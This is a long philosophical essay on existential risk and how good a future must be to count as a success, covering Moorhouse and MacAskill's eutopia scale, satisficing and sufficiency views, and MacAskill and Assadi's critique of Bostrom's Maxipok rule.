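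It is also hard to say when the catastrophe would happen. Suppose humans lose their influence in a hundred steps, each of which destroys 3% of the remaining expected value. No single step looks like a catastrophe, but by the end only about 5% of the value is left. Someone who defines a catastrophe as one terrible event would miss this loss. Greaves considers a definition that compares expected value at two different times, which would work here if the times were far enough apart. But people who wanted to stop at the twentieth step, with more than half the value still there, would be objecting to something that was not yet a catastrophe. They would need another standard, such as self-government, and the minimal criterion was supposed to make such standards unnecessary.

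### When people think extinction is uniquely bad

Parfit thought that losing the last 1% of humanity would be far worse than losing the first 99%, and he expected most people to disagree. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested this by asking people to rank no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. They used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% and everyone dying. Those who chose the second counted as finding extinction uniquely bad.

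The researchers gave different participants different versions of the question. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile and killed nobody. A third included a reminder that humanity could have a long future if it survived, even if most people died. A fourth described a very long future without war, crime or sadness, which humanity would reach unless it went extinct.

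| Version of the question | British public (1,251 people) | American public (855) | Oxford students (196) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | not asked |
| Reminder about the long term | 50% | 39% | not asked |
| Wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Each percentage is the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who gave the expected ranking. Parfit was right about how most people answer the plain question. The zebra and sterility results suggest this is partly because people think mainly about the victims, and a disaster that kills 80% already kills most of the people extinction would. In the American sample, the sterility result was close enough to the plain one that the difference could be due to chance.

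The version with the wonderful future had the largest effect. Some of that effect may have come from another difference, because people given this version were also told that humanity would certainly recover from the smaller catastrophe, while the plain version didn't mention recovery. But in a separate American survey by Schubert and colleagues, people who expected a better future also tended to think extinction was worse, with a fairly strong correlation of 0.51. On average, participants in that survey expected the future to be only about as good as the present.

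The researchers also recruited 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. Of those who gave the expected ranking, 86% found extinction uniquely bad when asked the plain question, and 95% did after reading about the wonderful future. Many had probably seen Parfit's example before. They may also have assumed a long and good future without anyone describing it.

### Existential hope

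The experiments fit an earlier definition from *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015), which defines an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. By this definition, how bad the event is depends on how good the future would otherwise have been.

Suppose extinction is worth 0, a mediocre future is worth 10 and a flourishing one is worth 100, and that the mediocre and flourishing futures are equally likely. The expected value is 55. An event that made the mediocre future certain would destroy 45 units, or 82% of the expected value, and would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. Now suppose the flourishing future is worth only 12. The expected value is 11, and the same event would destroy 9% of it, which would be a disappointment but not an existential catastrophe.

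Cotton-Barratt and Ord also name the opposite kind of event, one after which there is much more expected value than before. They call it a "eucatastrophe", J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. The origin of life may have been one, and escaping from a seemingly permanent world dictatorship would be another. They call the chance of such an event "existential hope".

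The same actions often reduce existential risk and increase existential hope. In the example where the mediocre future is worth 10 and the flourishing one 100, anyone who makes the flourishing future more likely does both. Greaves explains that risk and hope diverge when one outcome is already close to certain. If the flourishing future had a 95% chance, the expected value would be 95.5. Making that future certain would add only 4.5, whereas making the mediocre future certain would lose 85.5, so people in that position would have far more to lose than to gain.

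Cotton-Barratt and Ord note that failing to achieve a eucatastrophe is itself a catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, because he compares what happens with the best humanity could have reached. Two people could therefore both say they only want to avoid catastrophe, even if one would be satisfied with a safe and mediocre world and the other would consider it a disaster.

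## How good a future has to be to count as a success

People judge a society's future by very different standards. Some think a society has succeeded once its people have good lives. Others compare it with the best future it could have had, and by that standard even a wonderful society might have achieved only a small fraction of the good that was possible.

### Putting a number on a future

Calling a future half as good as the best possible one requires a scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill, who defend the demanding view, define theirs using gambles. Extinction is worth 0. The *best feasible future*, at the 99.99th percentile of how well things might go for humanity, is worth 1. If someone thinks a guaranteed future is exactly as good as a 30% chance of the best feasible one and a 70% chance of extinction, that guaranteed future is worth 0.3 to them. A *mostly-great future* is worth at least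 0.5, and a *eutopia* at least 0.9.

These thresholds are only convenient marks, since going from 0.1 to 0.2 is worth exactly as much as going from 0.45 to 0.55. The essay sets the zero point at extinction, but in the online discussion of *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the essay, one reader pointed out that dying out after a billion pleasant years would be a good outcome. MacAskill agreed that the essay should have said "near-term extinction".

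The scale works only for people whose preferences between gambles are orderly. Among other things, they must think that, of any two prospects, one is better or both are equally good. Chang argues that Mozart and Michelangelo are neither equally good nor one better than the other, and a pluralist might say the same of two very different societies. Moorhouse and MacAskill set such views aside, so their argument doesn't apply to someone who thinks futures have no common scale.

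### Common-sense utopia

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a future they call *common-sense utopia*, which most people would be delighted with. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, science advances safely, and the Earth is a natural paradise. Animals and digital minds hardly suffer.

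A society without unnecessary suffering could still have serious flaws that its inhabitants never notice. Someone would have to decide how much suffering is necessary. The society might ban the most valuable experiences available, much as most countries now ban most recreational drugs, and nobody would find out what they were missing. Its people might quickly use up resources that would have gone much further if they had waited. Digital minds might live comfortably but be owned as property. The society would also occupy only one solar system, when humanity might reach billions of galaxies.

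Moorhouse and MacAskill think an ideal society seems closer than it is for the same reason that people feel sure a bigger flat will make their lives nearly perfect. Once they move in, they get used to the space and start to notice the traffic. People living in common-sense utopia might also get used to it and see how much better things could be. This argument is weaker than it looks, because people who grow dissatisfied with a lovely flat may have discovered a real fault in it or may just have stopped noticing what is good about it.

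The possible flaws show that common-sense utopia would fall short by the standards of many moral views, but not that it would fall short by the standards of the correct one. Someone who sees nothing wrong with leaving other galaxies empty, for example, has not yet heard a reason to change their mind.

### Five scores multiplied together

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future may behave like a product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. Their toy model has five factors. Each gets a random score between 0 and 1, with every score equally likely, and no factor affects any other. The value of the future is the five scores multiplied together.

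The average value is (1/2)<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.03, and a future at the 75th percentile is worth 0.034. The example uses the 99.9th percentile as the best feasible future, which is worth 0.48. A mostly-great future must be worth at least half of that, or 0.24, and only about 1.5% of futures are. Under the paper's actual definition, which uses the 99.99th percentile, the best feasible future would be worth about 0.64, and only 0.6% of futures would reach half of that.

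Because the scores are multiplied together, one low score makes the value of the whole future low. A future that scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.1 on the fifth is worth about 0.07, although its average score is 0.74.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The table gives the share of futures that reach at least half the value of the best feasible future, defined as the 99.9th percentile, under different rules for combining the same five scores. In the right-hand column, all five factors always get the same score, the opposite extreme from independence.

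| Rule for combining the scores | Independent factors | Factors always equal |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 1.5% | 13% |
| Geometric mean | 41% | 50% |
| Average | 69% | 50% |

When the factors' scores are multiplied, completely dropping the assumption that the factors are independent makes a mostly-great future nearly nine times as likely. Real factors are probably linked to some extent. For example, a society that is good at noticing its mistakes about animals may also be good at noticing its mistakes about digital minds.

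The idea that goods multiply, so that lacking one makes the others worth less, matters more. Moorhouse and MacAskill support it with the example of someone whose life is going well in every way except for chronic pain or severe depression. That person's life may be closer to an ordinary life than to the best lives. This is convincing for pain, which spoils the enjoyment of nearly everything else. It's less convincing for other goods, since a society with no great music has lost something, but its friendships are worth as much as before.

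The middle row of the table raises another problem. The geometric mean is a root of the product, so the two rules put all possible futures in the same order. They differ only in how far apart they place the futures, and on this scale those distances determine which gambles are worth taking. Someone who multiplies the scores will risk extinction for a better future much more readily than someone who takes the geometric mean. We therefore can't use the model to decide which gambles to accept, because we already settled that when we chose to multiply.

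The model also assumes that low scores are as likely as high ones. If every score fell between 0.8 and 1, about 98% of futures would be mostly great, even if the factors were still independent and multiplied together. Low scores are not absurd, because Moorhouse and MacAskill are describing futures in which nobody tries harder than people do today to bring about the best outcome. But the 1.5% figure is an illustration rather than an estimate.

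A commenter on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* thought the model undermines its practical lesson. If the future depends on many factors, fixing one leaves the rest wrong, and the result is still a tiny fraction of the best. MacAskill replied that this is true of a hundred factors but perhaps not of five. If four factors are already perfect and the fifth is at 0.5, fixing the fifth doubles the value and achieves the best possible future. People might also improve all the factors together, for instance by reasoning better.

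### Linear and bounded views

In a more general argument, Moorhouse and MacAskill sort moral views by how much more value a civilisation could create with more resources (matter, energy and places to live). A view is *fussy* if very few futures come close to the best feasible one, and *easygoing* if many do.

On a *linear* view, twice the resources, used equally well, produce twice the value. One example is the view that value is the sum of everyone's wellbeing. Humanity could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so on this view an ideal society that filled the Milky Way and stopped there would achieve about one 20-billionth of the best feasible value.

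Settling every galaxy wouldn't be enough unless the settlers used them in nearly the best way. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect a few uses of resources to be far better than almost all the others. They cite a survey in which more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. They also cite Dostoevsky's claim that a few seconds of the bliss that came with his epilepsy were worth ten years of life, though they suspect he was exaggerating. People's guesses about how much more intense one remembered experience was than another are also poor evidence of what unfamiliar minds could feel. But the argument only requires that most ways of using a galaxy be less than half as good as the best way.

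Linear views imply that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guarantee of common-sense utopia. Even defenders of these views find this uncomfortable. One way to avoid the implication is to adopt a *bounded* view, on which goodness can't exceed some upper limit. Each extra galaxy of happy people then counts for less than the one before.

Whether a limit on value helps depends on what it applies to. If it applies to the whole universe, it makes almost no difference. The universe is probably vast and may contain many other civilisations, so humanity can change its total value only slightly. A curve is nearly straight over so small a range, so the view is linear in practice, and fussy.

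The limit could apply instead to the difference humanity makes. Suppose that *x* wonderful star systems are worth *x* / (1 + *x*). One is worth 0.5, nine are worth 0.9, and the total never reaches 1, however many there are. Common-sense utopia fills one star system, so it barely counts as mostly great.

This view still has to deal with bad things, and there are two ways to do it.

- **Separately.** Score the good and the bad on their own curves, then subtract. Imagine a civilisation of 10<sup>22</sup> star systems, all wonderful except for one that is as bad as the others are good. The good is worth almost exactly 1 and the bad costs 0.5, so the total is slightly under 0.5. A civilisation with one bad system in 10<sup>22</sup> is not mostly great, and this version is fussy about flaws.
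- **Jointly.** Subtract the bad from the good, then apply the curve to what is left. One bad system in 10<sup>22</sup> now makes no noticeable difference, so this version is easygoing.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think an easygoing view must set a fairly low limit on how good things can get, apply that limit to the difference humanity makes, and count good and bad together. They think such a view has odd consequences. A future with a million wonderful galaxies and a million terrible ones would be no better than extinction, because the two cancel out, but adding a single common-sense utopia around one star would make that future mostly great. If the view sets no limit on how bad things can get, it may also favour extinction, since a small chance of an enormous disaster can outweigh any good future.

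Another commenter proposed multiplying people's average wellbeing by a number that grows more and more slowly as the population rises. One extra star system then barely changes the value of two million galaxies, which avoids sudden jumps. MacAskill replied that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had already proposed such a theory, and that it too would probably favour extinction.

I wouldn't conclude much from most of these views being fussy, because some are more believable than others.

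The joint version has strange results about cancelling galaxies, but the linear view has a strange result about a 0.001% chance. Someone who finds the linear view's result harder to accept has a reason to prefer the joint version, even if it is the only easygoing view.

### Settling for good enough

The economist Herbert Simon used the word *satisficing* for choosing an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. His Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), describes two ways of handling a problem that is too complicated to solve exactly. Managers can simplify the problem until they can calculate the best answer to the simpler version, or they can keep more of the real detail and look for a good enough answer with reasonable effort.

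Someone selling a house satisfices if she picks a price and takes the first offer above it. This makes sense because she can't see next month's offers and waiting is expensive. If she could see every offer at once, these reasons for taking less than the highest would disappear. Simon's argument therefore gives a society that can't survey all its possible futures a good reason to satisfice, but it doesn't show that a good enough future is as good as a better one.

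The philosopher Michael Slote goes further in the lecture *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue*, arguing that people can rationally turn down what they know would be better for them because what they have is good enough. His best-known example is a person who has had a decent lunch and skips a snack he would enjoy because he is already satisfied. It is hard to call him irrational, but he is giving up only his own snack. A health minister who withheld a cure because the patients were fine as they were would need a stronger justification, since the patients would be the ones to lose out.

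Other philosophers have applied satisficing to morality, so that an act is right if its results are good enough. Bradley (2006), in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, objects that every version of this theory lets people bring about a worse outcome to prevent a better one. For example, if a value of 0.6 is good enough and a society is on course for 0.9, the theory would allow somebody to sabotage it down to 0.6.

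Defenders have tried to repair the theory. Richard Yetter Chappell limits how much effort morality can demand, but requires people to do as much good as they can with whatever effort they make. This forbids the sabotage, since leaving the society alone would take no more effort. Slater, in *Satisficing consequentialism still doesn't satisfy*, argues that a different objection defeats Chappell's version. *When Enough Is Not Enough Satisficing and Moral Efficiency* replaces fixed thresholds with a test of whether an act does enough good for the burden it imposes.

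Bradley's objection is strong against a rule for acting, but a success criterion doesn't have to be one. An examiner can set the pass mark at 40 without thinking it would be fine to lower a student's score from 90 to 40. Similarly, someone can call common-sense utopia a success and still condemn anyone who stopped it from getting better.

### Having enough

In "Equality as a Moral Ideal" (1987), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that what matters morally is whether each person has enough, not whether everyone has the same amount. Philosophers call this kind of view *sufficiency*. Frankfurt imagined ten people who each need five units of a medicine to live, when only forty units are available. If the medicine were divided equally, each person would get four units and all ten would die, but giving five units each to eight people would save those eight.

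Any standard based on having enough has to say where "enough" begins. Frankfurt thought a person has enough money if he is content not to have more, or if it would be reasonable for him to be. If the test is contentment, everyone in Society B has enough, because they are all content with what they have. If the test is whether contentment would be reasonable, someone has to judge that on grounds other than whether people are content.

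A threshold can also favor a small gain just below it over a much larger gain further down. Suppose 50 is enough, one person has 49 and another has 5, and a government can give either 1 to the first person or 40 to the second. If it aims to get as many people as possible to the threshold, it should help the person at 49.

The philosopher Paula Casal distinguished two claims about people having enough. The positive claim is that it matters a great deal whether they do. The negative claim is that once they do, it no longer matters how the rest is distributed. Most people accept some form of the positive claim, but the negative one is hard to believe. If everyone has enough and a government discovers a treatment that adds thirty healthy years to life, it still seems to matter whether only the president's friends can get it.

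A moderate view drops the negative claim and holds that improvements above the threshold count, but less than improvements below it. Applied to whole societies, it is much like an easygoing bounded view, although people usually come to it by thinking about poverty rather than a future spread across galaxies.

### How much people want in a perfect world

In *How much is enough in a perfect world?*, the psychologists Hornsey, Bain and colleagues (2018) asked 2,392 people in nine places, and then 5,650 in 27, how much of a good thing would be ideal. Participants chose their ideal levels of health, freedom, happiness, pleasure and self-esteem on scales from 0 to 100. They also wrote down their ideal IQ and how long they would like to live.

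Most of the average ideal levels fell between 70 and 80. In the first study, more than a third of participants wanted the maximum for health, but fewer than one in ten wanted it for happiness. The median participant wanted to live to 90 if they aged normally. With a pill for eternal youth, the median rose only to 120, although 29% wanted to live forever. Their average ideal IQ was about 123, where 100 is the average score.

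Hornsey and colleagues expected people to have more modest ideals in cultures they call "holistic", which are shaped mainly by traditions such as Buddhism, Confucianism or Hinduism. The larger study supported this, though the difference in ideal IQ was tiny.

| | Holistic cultures | Other cultures |
|---|---|---|
| Average ideal for oneself (0–100) | 72 | 78 |
| Ideal lifespan, ageing normally (median) | 85 | 90 |
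| Ideal lifespan, with eternal youth (median) | 100 | 150 |
| Average ideal IQ | 125 | 128 |

Krys, Kostoula and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living*. Using data on ideal life satisfaction in 61 countries, they find that people aim for the greatest possible happiness mainly in Western, educated, industrial, rich and democratic societies.

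Participants in the Hornsey studies also rated nine qualities of an ideal society, including freedom, morality, low crime and technological progress. In the larger study, average ratings ranged from 61 in South Korea to 82 in the Philippines. The researchers found no reliable difference between holistic and other cultures on these questions.

Hornsey and colleagues asked people what would be ideal, not what would be acceptable, and they point out that they are not studying satisficing. The results therefore don't support the view that a good enough future is all people want. Someone who chooses 75 for happiness thinks 75 is the best level, and perhaps that 100 would be worse. The top of the happiness scale meant "only happiness, no sadness ever", which would rule out grieving for a parent.

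The answers about lifespan may also reflect what people can imagine. Many of those who chose 120 were probably thinking about outliving their friends, though in a perfect world their friends would presumably have the pill too. Or they may have wanted no more than the longest life anyone has had because they thought more was out of reach. Nobody asked respondents how many happy people there should be, which is what separates common-sense utopia from the best feasible future on a linear view.

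### A sure thing or a 60% chance

Suppose humanity could choose between a guaranteed common-sense utopia and a gamble with a 60% chance of eutopia and a 40% chance of extinction. Extinction is worth 0 and a eutopia is worth between 0.9 and 1, so the gamble has an expected value between 0.54 and 0.6.

Moorhouse and MacAskill give an example in which common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on a linear view and 0.8 on two bounded views. The linear view favours a gamble on eutopia over a guarantee of common-sense utopia, while the bounded views favour the guarantee. A strict sufficiency view also favours the guarantee, even if the gamble has a 99.9% chance of producing eutopia, because no gain above the threshold justifies any risk of falling below it.

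Someone unsure which view is right could give each of the three a weight of one third. Common-sense utopia is then worth just over 0.53, so the gamble is better, but by less than 0.01 if the eutopia is only worth 0.9. This average treats the gap between extinction and the best feasible future as equally important on every view, which Moorhouse and MacAskill call arbitrary. It implies that when astronomers began to realise in the 1920s that the universe was vastly larger than they had thought, the discovery should have reduced the linear view's influence on small, familiar choices, which seems absurd. The methods Moorhouse and MacAskill find more plausible give the linear view more influence, and so favour the gamble more strongly.

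Most people would probably choose a guaranteed common-sense utopia over a 10% chance of the best future. In a summary for Forethought's newsletter, Moorhouse and MacAskill say that their own intuitions strongly favour the same choice, but they conclude that the intuition is mistaken.

That conclusion is awkward given how Moorhouse and MacAskill define value. Anyone who refuses the 60% gamble after careful thought has, by definition, valued common-sense utopia at more than 0.54. Telling them it is worth much less means telling them they are wrong about the gamble, which requires a general theory more certain than the judgement it overturns. The linear view is such a theory, but a confident refusal of the gamble is also evidence against it.

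The number also reflects both how good a future is and how people feel about risk. A woman might take a certain £400,000 over a 60% chance of £1 million while still agreeing that a million is two and a half times as much money. Likewise, someone could think eutopia is ten times as good as common-sense utopia but refuse to risk extinction for it.

They could also refuse because the gamble would be wrong. Haggstrom's point about consent applies, since a government that accepted the gamble would be staking the lives of people who never agreed to it. Moorhouse and MacAskill allow for this objection, noting that a moral view can fit their scale without requiring people to always bring about the best outcome.

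### Whether a wonderful society can be a failure

A doctor who spends forty years in one town may save a few hundred lives, while the inventor of a vaccine may save a hundred million, but nobody would call the doctor a failure. The same could be true of common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that futures like it would be "truly wonderful, in absolute terms". Their claim is about the fraction of possible value it achieves, and a small fraction alone doesn't show that a society has failed.

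Some futures fail by the standards people already apply to much smaller and poorer societies. If people in a common-sense utopia live well because they own digital minds that ought to be free, their society is wronging those minds, even if it has grown as large as possible. A society also fails if it lets some of its members suffer when it could easily help them.

It's harder to call a society a failure if its only shortcoming is that it never spread to other galaxies. Suppose a doctor discovered a cure, gave it to everyone in her town and never bothered to send the formula anywhere else. We would blame her despite the patients she cured, because people elsewhere died whom she could easily have saved. But an empty galaxy has nobody in it who needs help. Someone who thinks that possible people count as much as actual ones will still consider staying at home an enormous failure, while someone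 who thinks that only actual people can lose out will say that the society succeeded, though it could have been bigger.

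## Whether preventing catastrophe should come before everything else

Someone who thinks that even common-sense utopia falls far short of the best feasible future may still want to work only on keeping humanity alive, because an extinct civilisation can't improve. On this view, success involves more than avoiding catastrophe, but people alive today should work on avoiding it and leave the rest until the danger has passed.

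Bostrom's version of this advice is *Maxipok*, short for "maximise the probability of an OK outcome", where an OK outcome is any outcome without an existential catastrophe. It is meant for people who are trying to do good impartially. In 2003 he had argued that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for utilitarians who add up everyone's welfare and are neutral about risk. He was more careful about Maxipok, which he called at best "a rule of thumb or a prima facie suggestion" that other considerations can outweigh.

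MacAskill and Assadi argue against the Maxipok rule in full in *Beyond Existential Risk* and summarise the argument in *Against Maxipok* (2026). They agree that existential risk matters a great deal, but argue that anyone who follows Maxipok will ignore every improvement to the future that leaves the odds of catastrophe unchanged, and will sometimes do harm.

### A world government that costs more than it saves

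Suppose a future after an existential catastrophe is worth 0. The expected value of the future then depends on two numbers: P, the chance of avoiding catastrophe, and K, the average value of the future if humanity does avoid it. Let *b* be the baseline, in which someone wastes the time or money they could have used, and *x* the action they are considering. The gain from *x* is:

(P<sub>x</sub> − P<sub>b</sub>)K<sub>b</sub> + P<sub>x</sub>(K<sub>x</sub> − K<sub>b</sub>)

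MacAskill and Assadi distinguish existential impact, the gain from making catastrophe less likely, from trajectory impact, the gain from making the future better if catastrophe is avoided. Someone who follows Maxipok considers only existential impact.

In their main example, advanced bioweapons let small terrorist groups kill everyone on Earth, and there is a 1% chance that this happens during the century. A strong world government would reduce the chance to zero. It would also permanently reduce cultural and moral diversity and increase authoritarian control, which would make civilisation 5% worse at every later time. If the future without the government is worth 1 when humanity survives, the gain from forming it is:

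(1 − 0.99) × 1 + 1 × (0.95 − 1) = 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04

A follower of Maxipok would form the government anyway, because it improves the odds of survival.

The answer depends on how likely extinction is and how long the danger would last. If the government guaranteed a future with 95% of full value, it would be worth having when the chance of extinction without it was above 5%. Suppose terrorists posed the same 1% risk in each of six centuries and only the government could stop them. Without it, humanity would have about a 94% chance of surviving, so the guaranteed future would be slightly better, provided that nearly all the value came after those six centuries.

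Cotton-Barratt, in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, objects that a rule of thumb can't be false, since nobody expects it to be right every time. "Look both ways before crossing" is good advice even though it would be a mistake for someone running from a bull. He thinks we should judge Maxipok by how often it gives good answers compared with other rules the same people might follow.

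MacAskill and Assadi replace Bostrom's rule, Maxipok, with a precise claim and then argue against that claim. It holds that in the decisions that matter most for the long term, any action that is close to the best overall is also close to the best at reducing existential risk. For instance, an action that achieved 90% of the greatest possible overall gain would have to achieve at least 88% of the greatest possible reduction in existential risk. Cotton-Barratt says he might not have accepted this much stronger claim even when he broadly believed in Maxipok. He adds that proving better actions exist doesn't help people find them. MacAskill and Assadi suggest some, such as a temporary ban on claiming resources in space, but Cotton-Barratt thinks they haven't shown that people who pursued these would do better on average than people who followed Maxipok.

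He is right that one counterexample can't refute a rule of thumb. Whether Maxipok is a good rule depends on how common cases like the world government are. They will be rare if nearly all the futures in which we survive are about equally good, because changing which one we get would make little difference.

### Whether futures come in only two kinds

Bostrom wrote that the idea of existential risk is most useful if likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. MacAskill and Assadi call a strict version of this condition *Dichotomy*. Under Dichotomy, possible futures form two clusters, one worth little or nothing and the other worth a great deal, with very few in between, and no action can move a future outside the clusters. If this is true, the only important thing anyone can do is move probability from the bad cluster to the good one.

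One argument for putting the prevention of catastrophe first is that all sufficiently good societies will end up in much the same place. A rock passing a planet either gets pulled in by its gravity or escapes. Similarly, a society good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value might go on correcting its mistakes until it achieved 90%.

*Beyond Existential Risk* tests this idea with the example of an immortal dictator. He might learn what is morally best and not care. If he suspected that learning it would change his mind, he could make sure he never heard the arguments. A society without a dictator could also go wrong in many ways, for instance if its people cared mostly about themselves or had already made commitments they couldn't undo.

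A cleverer argument for convergence is based on how people spend money as they get richer. Suppose a woman's satisfaction is 1,000 × ln(*x*) + *y*, where *x* is what she spends on herself and *y* is what she spends on doing good. Each extra pound spent on herself adds 1,000/*x*, which falls as *x* rises, while each pound spent on doing good always adds 1. She therefore spends her first £1,000 on herself and everything after that on doing good. With £2,000 she gives away half, and with £1 million she gives away 99.9%. If most people are like this, people rich enough to own galaxies will use nearly all of their galaxies for moral purposes, even if they are only slightly altruistic.

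But some selfish wants don't fade as people get richer. Someone might want to live as long as physically possible, or collect star systems for their own sake. A man who wants to be the richest person alive can stop once he is, but if a million people want it, they all have to keep competing. People might also use their galaxies to serve a mistaken morality, such as by building endless temples to a god who doesn't exist. In the online discussion, one reader replied that people who want to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be, should come to agree as they share information. This seems plausible for people who consider themselves uncertain about what is right, but it doesn't apply to people loyal to a particular god or nation, since they aren't trying to find that out.

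Another argument for Dichotomy relies on a bounded view, on which goodness has an upper limit. If that limit is low, most futures in which humanity survives will come close to it. But the limit can't be so low that the present world is already near it, because then the future would have little to add and extinction would be a much smaller loss. The argument also needs an assumption about bad futures. If badness has no limit, the value of bad futures could fall anywhere below zero, and people could do a great deal of good by making a terrible future less terrible.

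### How much better the best things are

The third argument starts from the idea that the best use of resources might be enormously better than any ordinary one. MacAskill and Assadi call whatever produces the most value from a given amount of matter and energy "valorium". For a hedonist, it might be a computer designed to generate as much pleasure as possible per joule. If valorium is a thousand times better than nearly everything else people are likely to make, then almost any other future is worth close to nothing compared with one full of valorium.

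This conclusion depends on how much better valorium is than the things future people are likely to choose. Almost every possible arrangement of matter is worthless, but that isn't enough to establish it. Almost no possible arrangement is a car either, and General Motors still produces cars.

The evidence is mixed on whether some experiences are vastly better than others. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. But the perceived strength of light, sound and weight grows roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and some evidence suggests the same holds for pleasant feelings. Both patterns could be real. For example, holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, even though holding a baby is vastly better than eating ice cream.

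MacAskill and Assadi also ask readers to choose between ten years in which every moment is as good as the best experience of their lives, and three days of the best experience any being could have, followed by a little under ten years of feeling neither good nor bad. Ten years is about 1,200 times as long as three days, so anyone who prefers the ten years is judging that the best possible experience is less than about 1,200 times better than their own best. But they may prefer the ten years only because they can't imagine the best possible experience. Natural selection would favor making pain more intense than joy, because an animal can lose its whole future in a minute but can't gain nearly as much in that time. A being with a different evolutionary history might feel joys as intense as our worst pains.

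These considerations apply mostly to hedonism. It is even harder to tell whether the deepest possible appreciation of beauty is a thousand times better than an ordinary person's enjoyment of a sunset. MacAskill and Assadi stay agnostic, which seems right because so much of the evidence is introspection.

### When different groups own different galaxies

Even if valorium exists, it may not produce only two kinds of future. Suppose several groups divide up the galaxies, and those who want to produce valorium get 30%. The future will then achieve roughly 30% of the best possible value. If they had bargained for 31%, it would achieve roughly 31%. The same could happen if a single person spent part of her budget on valorium and part on herself. MacAskill and Assadi conclude that slightly increasing the influence of better moral views before anyone settles space could make the long-term future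 slightly better, even if doing so didn't prevent a catastrophe.

A reader of the forum version suggested that dividing resources among enough groups would have the opposite effect. Suppose each group has an independent 10% chance of choosing to produce valorium. With four equal groups, there is about a 66% chance that none of them does, and otherwise the share of resources devoted to valorium is at least 25%. With a million equal groups, that share will almost certainly be within a tenth of a percentage point of 10%. All surviving futures would then be worth about the same, so the most useful goal would be ensuring that humanity survived until the division.

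This reply assumes that the groups decide independently. If they all grew out of the same few cultures, or took advice from the same AI system, their choices would be linked, and a million of them might be no more predictable than four. Even if they are independent, something sets each group's chance at 10% rather than 20%, and someone who could raise it to 11% everywhere would make the future a tenth better. The reader may be right that such an average would be hard to influence, but that is a different objection from saying there is nothing to gain.

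### Being unsure which picture is right

Uncertainty also counts against Dichotomy. Suppose someone thinks two pictures of the future are equally likely. In one, the future is worth either 0 or 100. In the other, every value from 0 to 100 is equally likely. This person should think there is a 40% chance that the future is worth between 10 and 90, so they shouldn't plan as if its value must be close to 0 or close to 100.

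This argument fails if the stakes are much higher in the first picture. If its best future were worth 100,000 instead of 100, every future in the second picture would look close to worthless on the combined scale, and there would be two clusters again. MacAskill and Assadi therefore use five methods to compare the stakes across moral views. Putting a limit on goodness doesn't make the best futures better under any of them, but the valorium view has higher stakes under two. One of these two assumes that some familiar event, such as stubbing a toe, matters equally on every view, so a future a thousand times better than an ordinary good one counts for a thousand times as much.

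But someone who reasons this way also has to consider a view on which valorium is a hundred thousand times better than ordinary good things, and another on which it is ten billion times better. These views are less likely, but unless their probability falls as fast as their stakes rise, every decision will depend on the most extreme view anyone can think of. That is a good reason to distrust the method, but it doesn't give us a better one.

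Cotton-Barratt thinks the strict version of Dichotomy was never very plausible and that Maxipok can rely on a weaker one. On his version, most lock-ins that predictably damage the long-term future would leave it less than 10% as good as it would otherwise have been. Such lock-ins are themselves existential catastrophes, so someone who followed Maxipok would already be trying to prevent them. He accepts exceptions, including a universe divided equally between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that doesn't.

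If Cotton-Barratt is right, the world government is a misleading example because permanent authoritarian control would usually destroy far more than 5% of the value, so Maxipok would count against it. Such a large loss seems plausible if values are fixed permanently, since a civilisation that could never reconsider its morality would probably miss most of what was possible. It is less plausible if the division of resources is fixed, because small permanent losses are easy to imagine there. The weaker version of Maxipok is also harder to apply, because a follower has to work out which institutions would leave the future below 10%, and this takes much of the thinking about good futures that the rule was meant to make unnecessary.

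### Whether anything but catastrophe lasts

Another argument for putting catastrophe first is that the effects of other efforts may fade. The Roman Empire must have seemed permanent to many of its subjects, yet it fell, while an extinct species never comes back. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), an online discussion among several researchers, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen worried that attempts to improve values and institutions were much more likely to lose their effect over time than attempts to prevent extinction, unless some lock-in preserved the improvements.

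MacAskill replied that he thinks lock-in this century is quite a bit more likely than extinction. He put the chance of passing a point of no return for all intelligent life from Earth at perhaps 1% to 5%. Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction was at least as likely as lock-in. Neither gave a calculation, and Mogensen said he hadn't thought about it much.

MacAskill and Assadi describe two ways that lock-in could happen. First, artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, could be used to guard a constitution. Human guardians die and their successors reinterpret the constitution, but a digital guardian could copy itself exactly, store the copies in many places, and check its current goals against the originals. Second, if the distances between stars let a group defend its star system even against a much stronger attacker, the first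 division of space could be permanent. Earlier, more ordinary events would also matter. A dictator who seized power for ten years might use them to secure twenty more, during which the technology for permanent rule might arrive.

One reader doubted that even a machine's values would stay fixed. An AI ordered to protect freedom for a million years would keep learning about the world, and might come to understand "freedom" in a way its designers never intended. Backups would help it notice such a change, but it would still have to decide whether the change was a corruption or an improvement.

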